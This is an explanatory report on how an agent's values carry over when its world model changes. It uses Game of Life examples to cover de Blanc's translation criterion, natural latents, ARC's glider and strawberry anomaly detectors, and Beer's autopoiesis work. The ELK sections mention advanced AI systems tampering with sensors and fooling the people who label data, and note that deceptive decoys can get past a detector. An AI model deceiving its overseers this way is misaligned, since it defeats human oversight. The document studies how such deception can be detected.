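Because of the sensors, $\varphi$ matches the new ends to the old ends. At the new right end the agent is certain to see "right end", and in the old model only the fourth cell produces that symbol, so any probability that $\varphi$ assigns to other cells makes the match worse. No symbol identifies a particular middle cell in this way, and $\varphi$ divides the new third cell almost equally between the old second and third cells.

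The translation has to blur positions to some extent. If $\psi$ sent each old cell to a single new cell, it could reach at most four of the five. The translated model would then give the remaining cell zero probability, even though some move is certain to lead there, so the divergence would be infinite. Even with the best maps, predictions are poor in the middle. Moving right from the new third cell takes the agent to the fourth. But if the agent translates its position into the old model, moves right there and translates back, it gives the fourth cell a probability of only $0.503 \times 0.715 \approx 0.36$, a divergence of about 1.5 bits. De Blanc observes that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true at the ends, but the new third cell comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, lower than the probability of each of its neighbours.

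None of this affects the result for the agent's actual goal. If the utility is 1 at the old right end and 0 elsewhere, the formula gives 1 at the new right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

A goal in the middle of the corridor carries over less precisely. If the agent wanted to be in the old third cell, the new third cell gets a utility of 0.496 and the new fourth cell gets 1. The old third cell was both third from the left and second from the right, but these are different cells in the longer corridor. If the goal was the old second cell, the new second cell gets 1 and the new third gets 0.503. In both cases, the map gives the higher utility to the cell that keeps its position relative to the nearer end. This is a reasonable convention, but it wasn't part of the original goal.

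The translation also changes what the agent does. The agent has no action for standing still, so it can stay in place only at an end wall. In the old corridor, an agent that wants the third cell can be there at most every second step, so it averages 0.5 per step whichever neighbour it visits in between. In the new corridor, going back and forth between the fourth and third cells averages about 0.75, while going back and forth between the fourth and fifth averages 0.5. The agent now has a reason to spend half its time in the third cell, because $\varphi$ handles the poor fit between the models as if it were uncertainty about where the agent is.

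If the new model is much finer than the old one, the translated goal can also be too coarse. Suppose an agent knows of ten positions on a line, from 0 to 9, and wants to be as far along as possible, with a utility equal to its position. It then learns that there are a hundred positions, ten for each old one. If $\varphi$ sends each new position to the old one that contains it, positions 90 to 99 are all worth 9, and the agent has no reason to go beyond 90. One reader of de Blanc's paper suggested choosing the smoothest new utility function whose average over each block of ten equals the old utility. The straight line $y/10 - 0.45$, where $y$ is the new position, meets this condition. Another reader replied that a stochastic $\varphi$ can also change gradually, as it does in the corridor. In both cases, preferring smoothness is an extra assumption about what the agent wants.

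De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't tractable for large ontologies. For a Life board of ten by ten cells, a single transition matrix would have about $10^{60}$ entries. He also leaves open what to do when the sensors or motors change, or when the models use time steps of different lengths. A model of Life in terms of gliders, for example, might well use steps four times as long. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought it highly premature to look for specific algorithms, because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems.

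### Opposite goals with the same score

Even with more computing power, the criterion could not distinguish states that differ only in their utility, because it contains $T$ and $A$ but not the utility function.

Let $P$ be a permutation matrix that relabels the old states, and suppose that the relabelling leaves the old model unchanged: $P T_0^x P^{-1} = T_0^x$ for every action $x$, and $A_0 P = A_0$. Take any maps $\varphi$ and $\psi$, and replace them with $P\varphi$ and $\psi P^{-1}$. The four parts of the criterion then behave as follows:

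- $\psi P^{-1} T_0^x P \varphi = \psi T_0^x \varphi$, so the first sum stays the same.
- $A_0 P \varphi = A_0 \varphi$, so the first output term stays the same.
- $T_0^x$ equals $P T_0^x P^{-1}$, and its approximation is now $P(\varphi T_1^x \psi)P^{-1}$. Both have their rows and columns in the same new order, which doesn't affect the total divergence.
- $A_0$ equals $A_0 P^{-1}$, and its approximation is now $A_1 \psi P^{-1}$. Again the columns of both have only changed places.

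Both pairs of maps therefore have the same score. But if the row vector $u$ lists the old utilities, the first pair gives the new utilities $u\varphi$ and the second gives $uP\varphi$. These can differ if $u$ assigns different utilities to states that $P$ exchanges.

Suppose an agent wants a lamp in a locked room to be on. It can wait or press a button that toggles the lamp, but it never sees the lamp. If we swap the labels "on" and "off", pressing still changes the state, waiting still preserves it, and the sensors still show nothing. Now let the new model be an exact copy of the old one, with its states renamed $a$ and $b$. The map that sends $a$ to "on" and $b$ to "off" scores zero, the best possible score, and so does the reverse map. The random starting values of the hill-climbing determine whether the agent still wants the lamp on or now wants it off.

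This follows from de Blanc's requirement that labels should be irrelevant, because in this example only the label connects the utility to a state. An agent with good reason to think the lamp is on now could use that belief to break the tie, by preferring the map under which its old and new beliefs agree. De Blanc's criterion has no term for current beliefs, and adding one wouldn't help an agent that considered both states equally likely.

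Life has many symmetries of this kind. For example, rotating or reflecting a square board doesn't change how the rule works. Suppose an observer sees only the total number of live cells and can do nothing but wait. De Blanc's criterion then gives no reason to match north-east gliders with north-east gliders in the new model rather than with south-west ones. This is harmless for a value $u$ with $uP = u$, because then $uP\varphi = u\varphi$. A count of all gliders has this property for rotations and reflections, but a preference for north-east gliders does not. A value that treats symmetric states equally therefore avoids this ambiguity, though its translation may still go wrong in other ways.

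### Whether an agent can abandon its ontology

De Blanc's agent gives up one ontology for another. In a forum discussion of ontological crises, a critic objected that an agent whose prior and utility function share a single ontology can never make that switch. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. The agent will either become more and more confused or, if its prior is rich enough, find a way to explain its observations in the old terms. Either way, its utility function still applies unchanged.

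This is correct for an ideal Bayesian agent such as AIXI-atomic. It never has a crisis, because every universe it considers contains basic atoms it can count. But it also assigns no value to any diamond we could show it. The objection therefore shows that an agent can keep a well-defined utility function through any discovery, but that function may no longer refer to anything its designers wanted.

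As a partial answer, de Blanc expects that in practice the agent will start with a probability distribution over many ontologies. The programmers would write the utility function in one of them and translate it automatically to all the others before turning the agent on. Such an agent wouldn't have a crisis either, but the programmers would need a $\varphi$ for each translation. Another proposal lets the agent predict with any model but evaluate the results only in its original terms. That agent would also need $\varphi$ to convert each prediction into those terms.

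The objection is weaker for machines with limited computing power, which can't keep every hypothesis in one language from the start. According to Arbital, such a machine would probably use several levels of description, modeling wings when it designs aircraft and atoms when it does chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics, and a utility function that depends on the old representation could then fail.

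### Later work on translation

De Blanc's formula has a close relative in work on human feedback to AI systems. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, define a person's ontology as a function $\lambda$ that gives the strength of each feature the person cares about in a trajectory $\xi$, a sequence of states and actions. The value of the trajectory is $G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R \rangle$, the sum of the feature strengths weighted by how much the person likes each feature. Suppose another model uses different features $\mu(\xi)$, and a fixed matrix $M$ converts them, so that $\lambda(\xi) = M\mu(\xi)$. Then

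$$G(\xi) = \langle M\mu(\xi), R \rangle = \langle \mu(\xi), M^{\top} R \rangle,$$

and the weights for the new features are $M^{\top}R$. Lang and Forré prove that if such a linear translation exists and fits the person's beliefs about what they observe, the other model can represent every value that the person's own model allows.

For example, on a Life board that contains only well-separated blocks and gliders, a value of 1 per live cell becomes 4 per block and 5 per glider. No matrix works in the opposite direction, because a board with twenty live cells may contain five blocks or four gliders. Someone who values gliders can't express that value in a model that records only the number of live cells.

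Here we can write down $M$ because we know what blocks and gliders consist of. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions under which a translation must exist even if nobody has worked it out. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable quantities $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explain them with different latent variables, quantities that they do not observe directly. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be. Two conditions matter:

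- **Mediation:** $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the latent variable. Both agents' variables have to meet this condition.
- **Redundancy:** $X_1$ alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$ alone.

If $\Lambda$ meets both conditions, Alice has her guarantee. Everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common must pass through Bob's variable, and $\Lambda$ is something they have in common, so Bob's variable determines it. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his variable, since $X_2$ is independent of $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must therefore be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same argument, of $X_2$. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, because two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature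 and are otherwise independent.

The theorem is about concepts, but it also has a consequence for utilities. If $\Lambda = f(\Lambda_B)$, where $\Lambda_B$ is Bob's variable, then a utility function $U(\Lambda)$ becomes $U(f(\Lambda_B))$ in Bob's model. Suppose we know that Gosper's gun has been firing for a long time, but not which of the thirty steps of its cycle it has reached. We can work out the step from any stretch of its glider stream long enough to always contain a whole glider, and the step determines everything in that stretch. A value that depends on the gun's step would therefore carry over to any model that meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem does not guarantee this for a value that depends on the total number of live cells on a random board, because no single region determines that number.

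The requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is a serious restriction, because agents usually change their ontology when the old one has predicted badly. The two corridor models, for example, differ on whether three moves to the right from the left end are enough to reach the other end. Wentworth and Lorell allow their agents to disagree about other observables, so the theorem could still apply to the part of experience that the old model predicted well. De Blanc's criterion has no such guarantee, but it can be applied to models that make different predictions.

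*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) deals with models that gain a variable. It divides a utility function into local terms, one for each variable given its direct effects in a causal graph. Suppose that in the old graph a switch controls a lamp and the lamp makes a plant grow, and we then discover heat as a further link between the lamp and the growth. We need a new term for heat and a revised one for the lamp, whose direct effects have changed, but the terms for the switch and the growth can stay. This limits how much we have to reconsider, though someone still has to supply the new terms. The method also assumes that the old variables remain in the graph, which fails for carbon atoms if the new model contains only quantum fields.

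Reverse Bayesianism, which *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) traces to Karni and Vierø, is a rule for updating beliefs when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities. The agent preserves the ratios of its old probabilities, so that $\pi_1(E)/\pi_1(F) = \pi_0(E)/\pi_0(F)$ for all old events $E$ and $F$. We could similarly preserve the relative sizes of the utility differences between old outcomes, but this would still leave the new outcomes without a value. For instance, if an agent that avoids gambles with one resource discovers a second, its old preferences don't determine how cautious to be with the new one.

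*Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (2026) proposes a test for when an old descriptive language needs new terms. The agent first tries to refit its old descriptions to the new data. Adding a law or concept to the language is justified if the descriptions remain inconsistent after refitting and the addition reduces the inconsistency. For example, velocities can't just be added together at high speeds, and the descriptions become consistent again only after the agent adds an invariant speed and the relativistic rule for combining velocities. An agent could use this test to recognise that it needs a new ontology, but it would still need another method to translate its utilities.

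Most of these methods assume a utility function that is already complete in some model. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* rejects one version of this assumption, the "reductive" view that utility is a function of the world's physical configuration. If an agent's preferences are directly about diamonds or people, there may be no underlying function over particles for a translation to recover. There might then be no answer to whether carbon-14 counts as carbon until someone decides.

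## Pointing at an object inside a learned model

De Blanc's translation starts from a value already written in terms of the old model's states. If a machine has learned its model by itself, its designers may have no such starting point, and they first have to find the part of the model that their value is about.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, works on a version of this problem that it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The aim is to use a model's internal computation to learn what is really happening, even when the sensors are misleading. In ARC's standard example, a thief could steal a diamond from a vault and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, moved the problem into Life in *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022), which asks how observers who have never seen the grid could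 define "glider".

### Two sensors and a hidden grid

Christiano imagines scientists who don't know the rule of Life. They have two sensors, A and B, each of which reports at every step whether one particular cell is live. B is 25 cells from A along a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 percent of steps (0.1 percent of 0.1 percent). The scientists find that this happens on 0.01 percent of steps, a hundred times as often. (Christiano made these figures up for illustration.) They call this an A-B pattern, suspect that something travels from A to B, and name it a glider without knowing what it consists of. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it covers the 25 cells in 100 steps.

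The scientists then train a generative model on their records. The model is a function that turns a string of random bits into a sequence of readings for both sensors. Suppose training produces a model that uses the random bits to fill a large grid, with 10 percent of cells live, runs the rule of Life for 1,000 steps and outputs the states of the two sensor cells. It produces A-B patterns as often as the world does, so gliders must appear somewhere in its simulated grid.

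This is a generous assumption, because the model's base level is now the same as the world's. The commenter Ramana Kumar also asked how scientists who don't know the rule could reason about live cells. Christiano replied that they do know how their model works. They are like people who can follow the activations in a neural network without knowing what any of them stands for.

### Explaining the correlation

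ARC planned to explain why the model produces so many A-B patterns, and to use that explanation to define a glider. The explanation is a heuristic argument, an estimate that treats things as independent until someone points out a connection between them.

The simplest heuristic argument treats every cell as independent at every step. If each cell is live with probability $p$, the probability that a given cell is live one step later is

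$$f(p) = 56\,p^3(1-p)^5 + 28\,p^3(1-p)^6.$$

The first term covers cells with exactly three live neighbours, which can happen in 56 ways. The second covers live cells with exactly two, which can happen in 28. For $p = 0.1$, the density falls from 10 percent to about 4.8 percent, which Christiano rounds to 5. The formula is exact because the cells are independent at the start.

The formula is unreliable after the first step. If we put 0.048 back into it and keep repeating, the density falls to 0.7 percent, then to 0.003 percent, and then to about two cells in a trillion. A real board doesn't empty like this, because live cells cluster after the first step and some clusters settle into patterns that last. The formula can also overestimate the density. From a starting density of 20 percent, repeating it gives about 37 percent, while Beer's random boards ended up at 2.9 percent.

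For the scientists, the more serious defect is that the argument treats the two sensors as independent too, so it explains none of the excess. Christiano therefore adds a specific chain of events:

- The starting grid happens to contain the five live cells of a glider, with a probability of about 0.004 percent per cell.
- Nothing gets in its way. The simple argument makes this likely, since it predicts an almost empty board.
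- If the glider is on the right diagonal, the rule of Life takes it through A and, 100 steps later, through B.

The estimate for A-B patterns is now about 0.004 percent of steps. That is forty times the rate for coincidences but less than half the rate the scientists observed.

Christiano doesn't show how he got 0.004 percent, but it equals $4 \times 0.1^5$, with one term for each phase of a glider that travels in the right direction. A more careful count gives a similar estimate of $20 \times 0.1^5 \times 0.9^{17}$, or about 0.0033 percent. There are twenty possibilities instead of four because any of the glider's five cells could be the one that sets off sensor A, and the factor $0.9^{17}$ accounts for the seventeen dead cells in Beer's definition of a glider.

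### From an explanation to a detector

The scientists want to know whether a particular A-B pattern was due to a glider. The explanation is that a glider appears at the start and nothing gets in its way, so they check whether both happened inside the model in that case. If both did, they attribute the pattern to a glider. Otherwise, they attribute it to coincidence or something else.

Anyone who read this explanation would soon see that a glider is a pattern of five cells and could write a counter for it by hand, like the one earlier in this report. Christiano wants a test that doesn't require anyone to understand the explanation, because an explanation of a model with trillions of parameters might be too long to read. The test must therefore automatically measure how far a given argument accounts for a given case. This is easy in the glider example, but Christiano didn't know whether it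 was possible for heuristic arguments in general.

Even here, the detector would miss many gliders. On Beer's random boards, nearly all the later gliders had formed after the start. A glider that forms at step 40 fails the first part of the test even if it sets off both sensors. Christiano acknowledges that a better argument would include gliders that form later. It would then have to cover the many ways debris can turn into a glider, or else make a glider's origin irrelevant.

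### Other causes of the same readings

A better argument would probably also include causes unrelated to gliders. Christiano gives two examples. On 0.0001 percent of steps, both sensors fire by coincidence. On perhaps 0.000001 percent, an acorn (a small pattern that grows chaotically for a long time) appears between the sensors and its debris happens to reach both, though he isn't sure an acorn can really do this. An argument that includes gliders and both of these other causes accounts for every A-B pattern, so it would be useless for detecting gliders.

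Asking for an explanation of the correlation instead of the patterns helps. Coincidences produce some A-B patterns but add nothing to the correlation, so the scientists can leave them out. Acorns do add to the correlation, and so would a machine that someone built to convince the scientists that a glider was passing. Such a machine is possible if the sensors are themselves patterns of cells.

Suppose gliders explain 99.99 percent of the correlation in the training data and acorns explain the remaining 0.01 percent. ARC first hoped that the simplest argument explaining most of the correlation would leave out the acorns, but came to doubt that this would always work. Its approach in late 2022 was to set a threshold, say 99.9 percent, and consider every argument that explains at least that much of the correlation. If any of these arguments does not explain a new case, the detector flags the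 case as possibly not a glider. An argument that leaves out acorns still explains 99.99 percent, so the detector flags every acorn.

The threshold separates causes only by how common they were in the training data. If decoys had produced 1 percent of the correlation, no argument that left them out could reach the 99.9 percent threshold, so the detector would accept decoys as gliders. The scientists therefore need training data that is almost free of deception, though they don't need to know what a deception would look like.

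### Gliders from a gun

The scientists may also want to include some rare causes. Suppose a glider gun forms by chance and sends a stream of gliders past both sensors. We would count these as gliders, but the detector flags them because its argument depends on gliders forming at random. Christiano considers this a potentially serious problem. The gun can fairly be called an anomaly, but the scientists wanted to detect gliders, and a detector that flags everything unusual would not solve ELK.

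They could add examples of guns to the training data if they had any. But guns might occur only in worlds that also contain advanced AI systems, which could tamper with the sensors and fool the people who label the examples.

Christiano's proposed repair is to look for the latest common cause of the two readings. The gun is a common cause of both, but so is the glider once it has left the gun, and the glider comes later. To pick it out, the scientists would consider only arguments that explain three things at once:

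- the correlation between A and B in the training data;
- the fact that A fired in the new case;
- the fact that B fired in the new case.

The detector would flag a new case if the A-B correlation there was left unexplained by any argument that explained both the training data and why B fired. To explain the training data, an argument has to include the inference that if a glider passes A and meets no debris, B fires 100 steps later. To explain why B fired in the new case, it has to show that a glider passed A and met no debris, wherever that glider came from. An argument that does both already explains the A-B correlation. If the sensors fired for separate reasons, an argument could explain each firing without connecting them, and the detector would flag the case.

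It's unclear what a correlation in a single case even means, since a correlation is normally a property of many. Christiano thought that ARC could make sense of it for one kind of heuristic argument, but he wasn't sure that the proposal would work. If it did, he expected roughly these verdicts:

| What happens | Does the detector accept it? |
|---|---|
| One glider passes A and a different one passes B | No |
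| A glider passes A and hits debris, and a new glider forms nearby and flies to B | No |
| A glider starts to break up on one piece of debris, and a second piece restores it | Probably not, unless such rescues are common in the training data |
| A gun makes the glider | Yes, if the repair works |
| Machinery clears the debris out of the glider's way | Yes, if the repair works, though it also depends on how the scientists specify a glider |

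A hand-written counter would find a glider at both sensors in every row, because it looks only at shape.

### Splitting an argument into special cases

The rule that any adequate argument can raise a flag has its own flaw, which is that the detector would flag every board. On a new board with an ordinary glider, we can pick four cells, far from the glider's path, that were live at the start. In the training data, those four cells were all live at the start in only one case in ten thousand. If we restrict the usual argument to boards where at least one of the four starts dead, it still explains 99.99 percent of the correlation, but it doesn't apply to the new board, so the detector flags it. Every board contains such a set of cells.

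Christiano mentions that choosing the simplest argument might prevent this, but ARC was exploring other repairs. One relies on the fact that the restricted argument never uses its assumption about the four cells. The glider reaches B in the same way whether they are live or dead, so we could say that the argument also covers the new board. The other repair starts from a single good argument and lets the scientists drop parts of it, such as the part about acorns, but not add conditions, such as one about four irrelevant cells. Both repairs need an exact account of what an argument's parts are and which of them it uses, and Christiano's informal arguments don't provide one.

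### The copied strawberry

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI alignment, often discusses the problem of getting a very capable AI to put a strawberry on a plate. Christiano applies the same method to this problem. Redness, seeds, a green stem and a certain flavour tend to occur together, and a strawberry is whatever normally explains why they do. He sets the threshold at 99.9999 percent.

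A strawberry that a robot picks in a field should pass, although if no robot has ever picked one before, this depends on the same unproven repair as the gun case. A laboratory imitation, a berry from a plant grown from a synthetic copy of a strawberry's genome, and an atom-for-atom replica all fail.

The replica looks and tastes right because it has the physical properties of a strawberry. But it has those properties together because a machine copied them, and the machine could have copied only some of them. In the training data, the properties occur together because strawberries come from other strawberries. An argument can explain practically all of the training data without mentioning copying machines, so the detector flags the replica.

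Christiano first thought this was a bug but later became convinced that it was exactly right. If he asked an AI to move him from one place to another, he wouldn't want it to kill him and assemble a perfect copy at the destination. One reader replied that this would be fine, because a person is an information system. Most people would probably accept a perfect copy of a strawberry that they only wanted to eat.

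Earlier we distinguished values over states from values over histories. Christiano's concept of a strawberry depends on history, because the replica and the original are in the same state but have different histories. His concept of a glider seems to depend only on state. He hopes that a glider from a gun will count as a glider, and it is cell for cell the same as one that formed by chance.

The difference comes from the choice of observations. Sensors A and B respond to the same glider at two moments, so their latest common cause is the glider in flight. Redness and flavour are different properties of a berry, and their latest common cause lies further back, in the ancestry of strawberries. If the scientists had started from two photographs of one berry, taken a minute apart, the latest common cause would be the berry in front of the camera, and a replica would presumably pass. So the method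 can produce either concept depending on the observations, and people who don't notice this will choose between them by accident.

### Extending a concept from easy cases

Christiano's scientists learn from cases in which their sensors are reliable and hope that what they learn also applies to stranger cases. Another 2022 forum post, written in response to ARC's request for feedback on ELK, discusses what would follow if an automatic method could do this reliably.

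The paper considers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, over a set $C$ of cases. People can answer it perfectly for the cases in an easy set $E$. A predictor forecasts the sensor readings for each case and leaves a record of its intermediate calculations, and a reporter is a function that turns this record into a yes or a no. A reporter is conservative if it never returns a yes when the true answer is no, and helpful if it returns a yes for at least one case outside $E$. An automated ontology identifier is a method that takes labelled cases from $E$ and finds a conservative and helpful reporter, provided the predictor's calculations contain what is needed.

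The method can be repeated. Since the reporter is conservative, we can trust its new yes and add that case to the easy set. We then train another predictor, find another reporter, and accept a yes from either of them. If we can always find a suitable predictor while any case with the answer yes remains, the process stops exactly when the answer to every remaining case is no. At that point, it answers every case in $C$ correctly. The paper does not prove that the process ever stops, and with infinitely many cases it might continue forever.

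They found the conclusion suspicious. Suppose surgery turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog passes every health test its owner knows, but it can't digest any food on Earth and starves. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. So whether mirroring matters depends on what we want from the object. The easy set contained only neutral facts, so it is unclear where the method got its information about our values.

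Commenters gave several answers:

- The information comes from the assumption that a true answer exists for every case. That assumption already includes all the difficult decisions about what counts as a diamond.
- The argument needs a suitable predictor for every set between $E$ and $C$. The more disputed cases $C$ contains, the less plausible this becomes, so a strange conclusion is no surprise.
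- A reporter could label some cases as ambiguous. A planner could then look for plans that clearly keep the diamond safe and avoid the rest.

The first two answers seem right to me as a matter of logic, and they explain why the writers found no formal contradiction.

The third is harder to carry out, because a reporter has to recognise that a case is ambiguous. The dog's owner has never heard of mirror-image molecules and wouldn't think to call the case ambiguous.

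Christiano's detector would presumably flag both the dog and the diamond, since neither has a normal origin. This is cautious, but it rejects a good diamond, and only someone who knew what diamonds are for could correct this. The same problem occurs in Life, where the mirror image of a glider is also a glider but may travel in a different direction, so a computer that depends on the glider's arrival could fail.

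### Natural latents between the sensors

Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents, discussed in the previous section, offer another way to decide whether other models will share the concept "a glider is passing". The observables here are the two sensor readings. If a latent variable $\Lambda$ satisfies the mediation and redundancy conditions, then the latent variable $\Lambda_B$ of any other model that the theorem covers determines $\Lambda$.

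Real cases meet these conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits and prove that

$$H(\Lambda \mid \Lambda_B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

The left side is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains given $\Lambda_B$. On the right, $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measures how far $\Lambda_B$ falls short of explaining the connection, and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing only one of the observables.

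In the worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, and knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority. The flips are independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is zero, and the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

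We can apply the same calculation to Christiano's sensors. Let $\Lambda$ record whether a glider flies from A to B, and suppose that gliders are the only connection between the two. When A fires, a glider is responsible only about one time in ten. Gliders are so rare that the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ is only about 0.00146 bits to begin with. A reading from A reduces it to about 0.00047 bits, averaged over all steps. The theorem's bound is 0.00093 bits, or 64 percent of the initial uncertainty, so it guarantees rather little about gliders.

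Sensors that each showed a whole patch of cells would help. Suppose the board is empty apart from occasional gliders on this diagonal. Each patch then shows whether a glider is passing and exactly where it is in its cycle. This information is an exact natural latent, because either patch reveals it and the patches have nothing else in common. If there is debris between the patches, a glider may pass the first and never reach the second, so the latent is approximate again.

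A natural latent doesn't depend on how things came about. Two portions of a gas have the same temperature however someone heated them, and a glider from a gun looks the same in both patches as any other glider, so guns need no special fix. But if one glider passes A and a different one passes B with the right timing, the patches also look the same, and the latent has the same value. Christiano's detector would distinguish this from a single glider passing both, because its output depends on what happened in between.

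The theorem guarantees only that the other model's latent variable contains the information, so someone still has to find the function that extracts it.

### Heuristic arguments after 2022

Christiano's proposal depended on a theory of heuristic arguments that didn't exist yet. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) had set out the problem shortly before. It defined a heuristic estimator, listed open problems, and proposed in an appendix a method based on cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a set of variables are their averages, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the variables depart from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. The scientists' puzzle is itself a second-order cumulant, the covariance of the two readings:

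$$0.0001 - 0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000099.$$

The calculation that gave an empty board tracked only averages from one step to the next. Cumulant propagation also tracks higher-order cumulants, so it can represent correlations between neighbouring cells after the first step. Christiano thought that, for heuristic arguments of this kind, ARC could test whether an explanation covers a particular case.

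Progress on the general theory was slow. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) tried to formalize the idea that a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable. It rejected one candidate, which failed even for small, simple sets of arguments, and left the question open. ARC researchers also tried to estimate how often small language models produce very rare outputs. ARC reported that the method inspired by heuristic arguments did better than sampling many outputs, but no better than searching for inputs that cause the rare behaviour.

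In 2025 ARC adopted a narrower goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The goal is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. As ARC's Jacob Hilton presents it in his talk *Low probability estimation*, the conjecture is roughly that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that works from the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

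The first substantial result came in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied the average output, over random inputs, of multilayer perceptrons, which are simple neural networks, with random weights and $n$ units in each layer. Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs for a typical error of $\varepsilon$, and each run takes about $n^2$ operations, so the total number of operations grows as $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The paper's best version of cumulant propagation never runs the network on an input, and its number of operations grows only as $n/\varepsilon^2$ when the required error is small enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

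The proof covers fixed-depth networks with polynomial activation functions, although the experiments used a more common function. The restriction to random weights matters more here, because a network that has learned nothing contains no counterpart of a glider, so the result doesn't test whether the method can find one. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls the result an early step. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to improve the algorithms and offers at least $100,000 in prizes.

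In a post ARC published in June 2026, one of its researchers, speaking only for himself, described the plan for trained networks. The plan is to watch a network during training, detect structure as it forms, and use that structure to improve estimates of how the network will behave. But someone must still specify the quantity to estimate. Wu and colleagues can do this because their quantity is a formula applied to the network's output. The scientists with the two sensors had no formula for a glider and hoped the explanation would give them one.

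## Telling an agent from the cells around it

The scientists with two sensors wanted to know whether a glider had passed. A theory that counts agents also has to determine which cells make up the glider and whether a glider is the kind of thing that acts. Researchers in artificial life have worked mostly on the question of boundaries, while those who define agency usually take the boundary as given.

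### The glider as a network of processes

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that a living thing is a network of processes that keeps producing its own parts and boundary. They called this autopoiesis, or self-production. Cells and bodies are too complicated to test this idea exactly, so Randall Beer tested it on a glider in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004) and has kept returning to the example since.

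Beer and colleagues define a process as what the rule does to one cell, given the three-by-three patch centred on it. Production brings a dead cell to life, destruction kills a live one, and two kinds of maintenance keep a live cell live or a dead cell dead. One process depends on another if it needs the cell state that results from the other. A network of processes is closed when its processes keep providing the cell states that the others need.

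This identifies exactly which cells belong to the glider. They are the same 22 cells, five live and seventeen dead, that Beer requires when counting gliders. No live cell has a neighbour outside this set, so at any one step the surroundings can affect the glider only by changing what happens to its dead cells. Allowing for all possible surroundings, the complete network has 352 processes (22 for each of the sixteen glider patterns) and 5,912 dependencies. Nothing in the network depends on the results of 32 of these processes. They involve cells that the glider sheds as it moves, and they don't belong to the closed part.

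Beer and colleagues also worked in reverse, reassembling all sixteen patterns from the list of dependencies. The list already contains geometry, because each process in it records how its nine cells lie relative to each other. A description in terms of these dependencies may therefore not be enough to specify a value without relying on shapes.

### What a glider can survive

As we saw earlier, about 0.13 percent of all possible surroundings leave a glider intact for one step. Beer and colleagues divide the harmless surroundings into six classes, according to which glider pattern comes next. Some of them change the glider without destroying it. Here is an example, with a glider in the upper part of the board, one extra live cell at the top right, and a blinker at the bottom left. (A blinker is a row of three live cells that normally turns by ninety degrees at every step.)

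```
step 0          step 1          step 2
. . . . . O     . . . . . .     . . . . . .
. . . O . .     . . . . O .     . . . O . .
. . . . O .     . . O . O .     . . . . O O
. . O O O .     . . . O O .     . . . O O .
. . . . . .     . . . . . .     . . . . . .
O O O . . .     . O . . . .     . . . . . .
. . . . . .     . O . . . .     . . . . . .
```

The extra cell gives a dead cell of the glider a third live neighbour, so that cell comes to life when it would otherwise stay dead. The cell below the middle of the glider's bottom row would normally come to life, but the blinker gives it a fourth live neighbour, so it stays dead. At step 1 the glider has the shape it would normally reach at step 2, but one row higher. By step 2 the blinker has disappeared, leaving a lone glider one step ahead in its cycle and on a different path.

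*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) is Beer's fuller treatment of such encounters. It maps the glider's reaction to every disturbance it can survive, and Beer calls the result the glider's cognitive domain. It also describes what a glider could "know" about its surroundings. In our example, someone who knew the glider's starting point could tell from its later position that it had met something. A dent in a car door carries information about a collision in the same way, so this is knowledge in a very thin sense.

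The glider also changes its surroundings, as the blinker shows. For very small boards, Beer's *Bittorio revisited* (2019) uses one graph to describe how the glider responds to its environment and another to describe how the environment responds to the glider. Together, the graphs determine every possible history of a glider on such a board. Gaul's 2025 thesis, *Biological Organisation and Viability*, continues this work in other cellular automata and in Euclidean automata, where space is continuous.

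Patterns much simpler than gliders also satisfy closure. Each live cell of a block stays live because the other three do, and the dead cells around it stay dead for the same reason, so the block's processes supply each other's conditions forever. A contributor to *The Observer*, a newsletter about autopoiesis, asked readers whether the block, the blinker and the glider count as autopoietic. Conor Doherty replied that the block is organizationally closed but not really autopoietic, because it has no equivalent of a metabolism and is "more like a rock".

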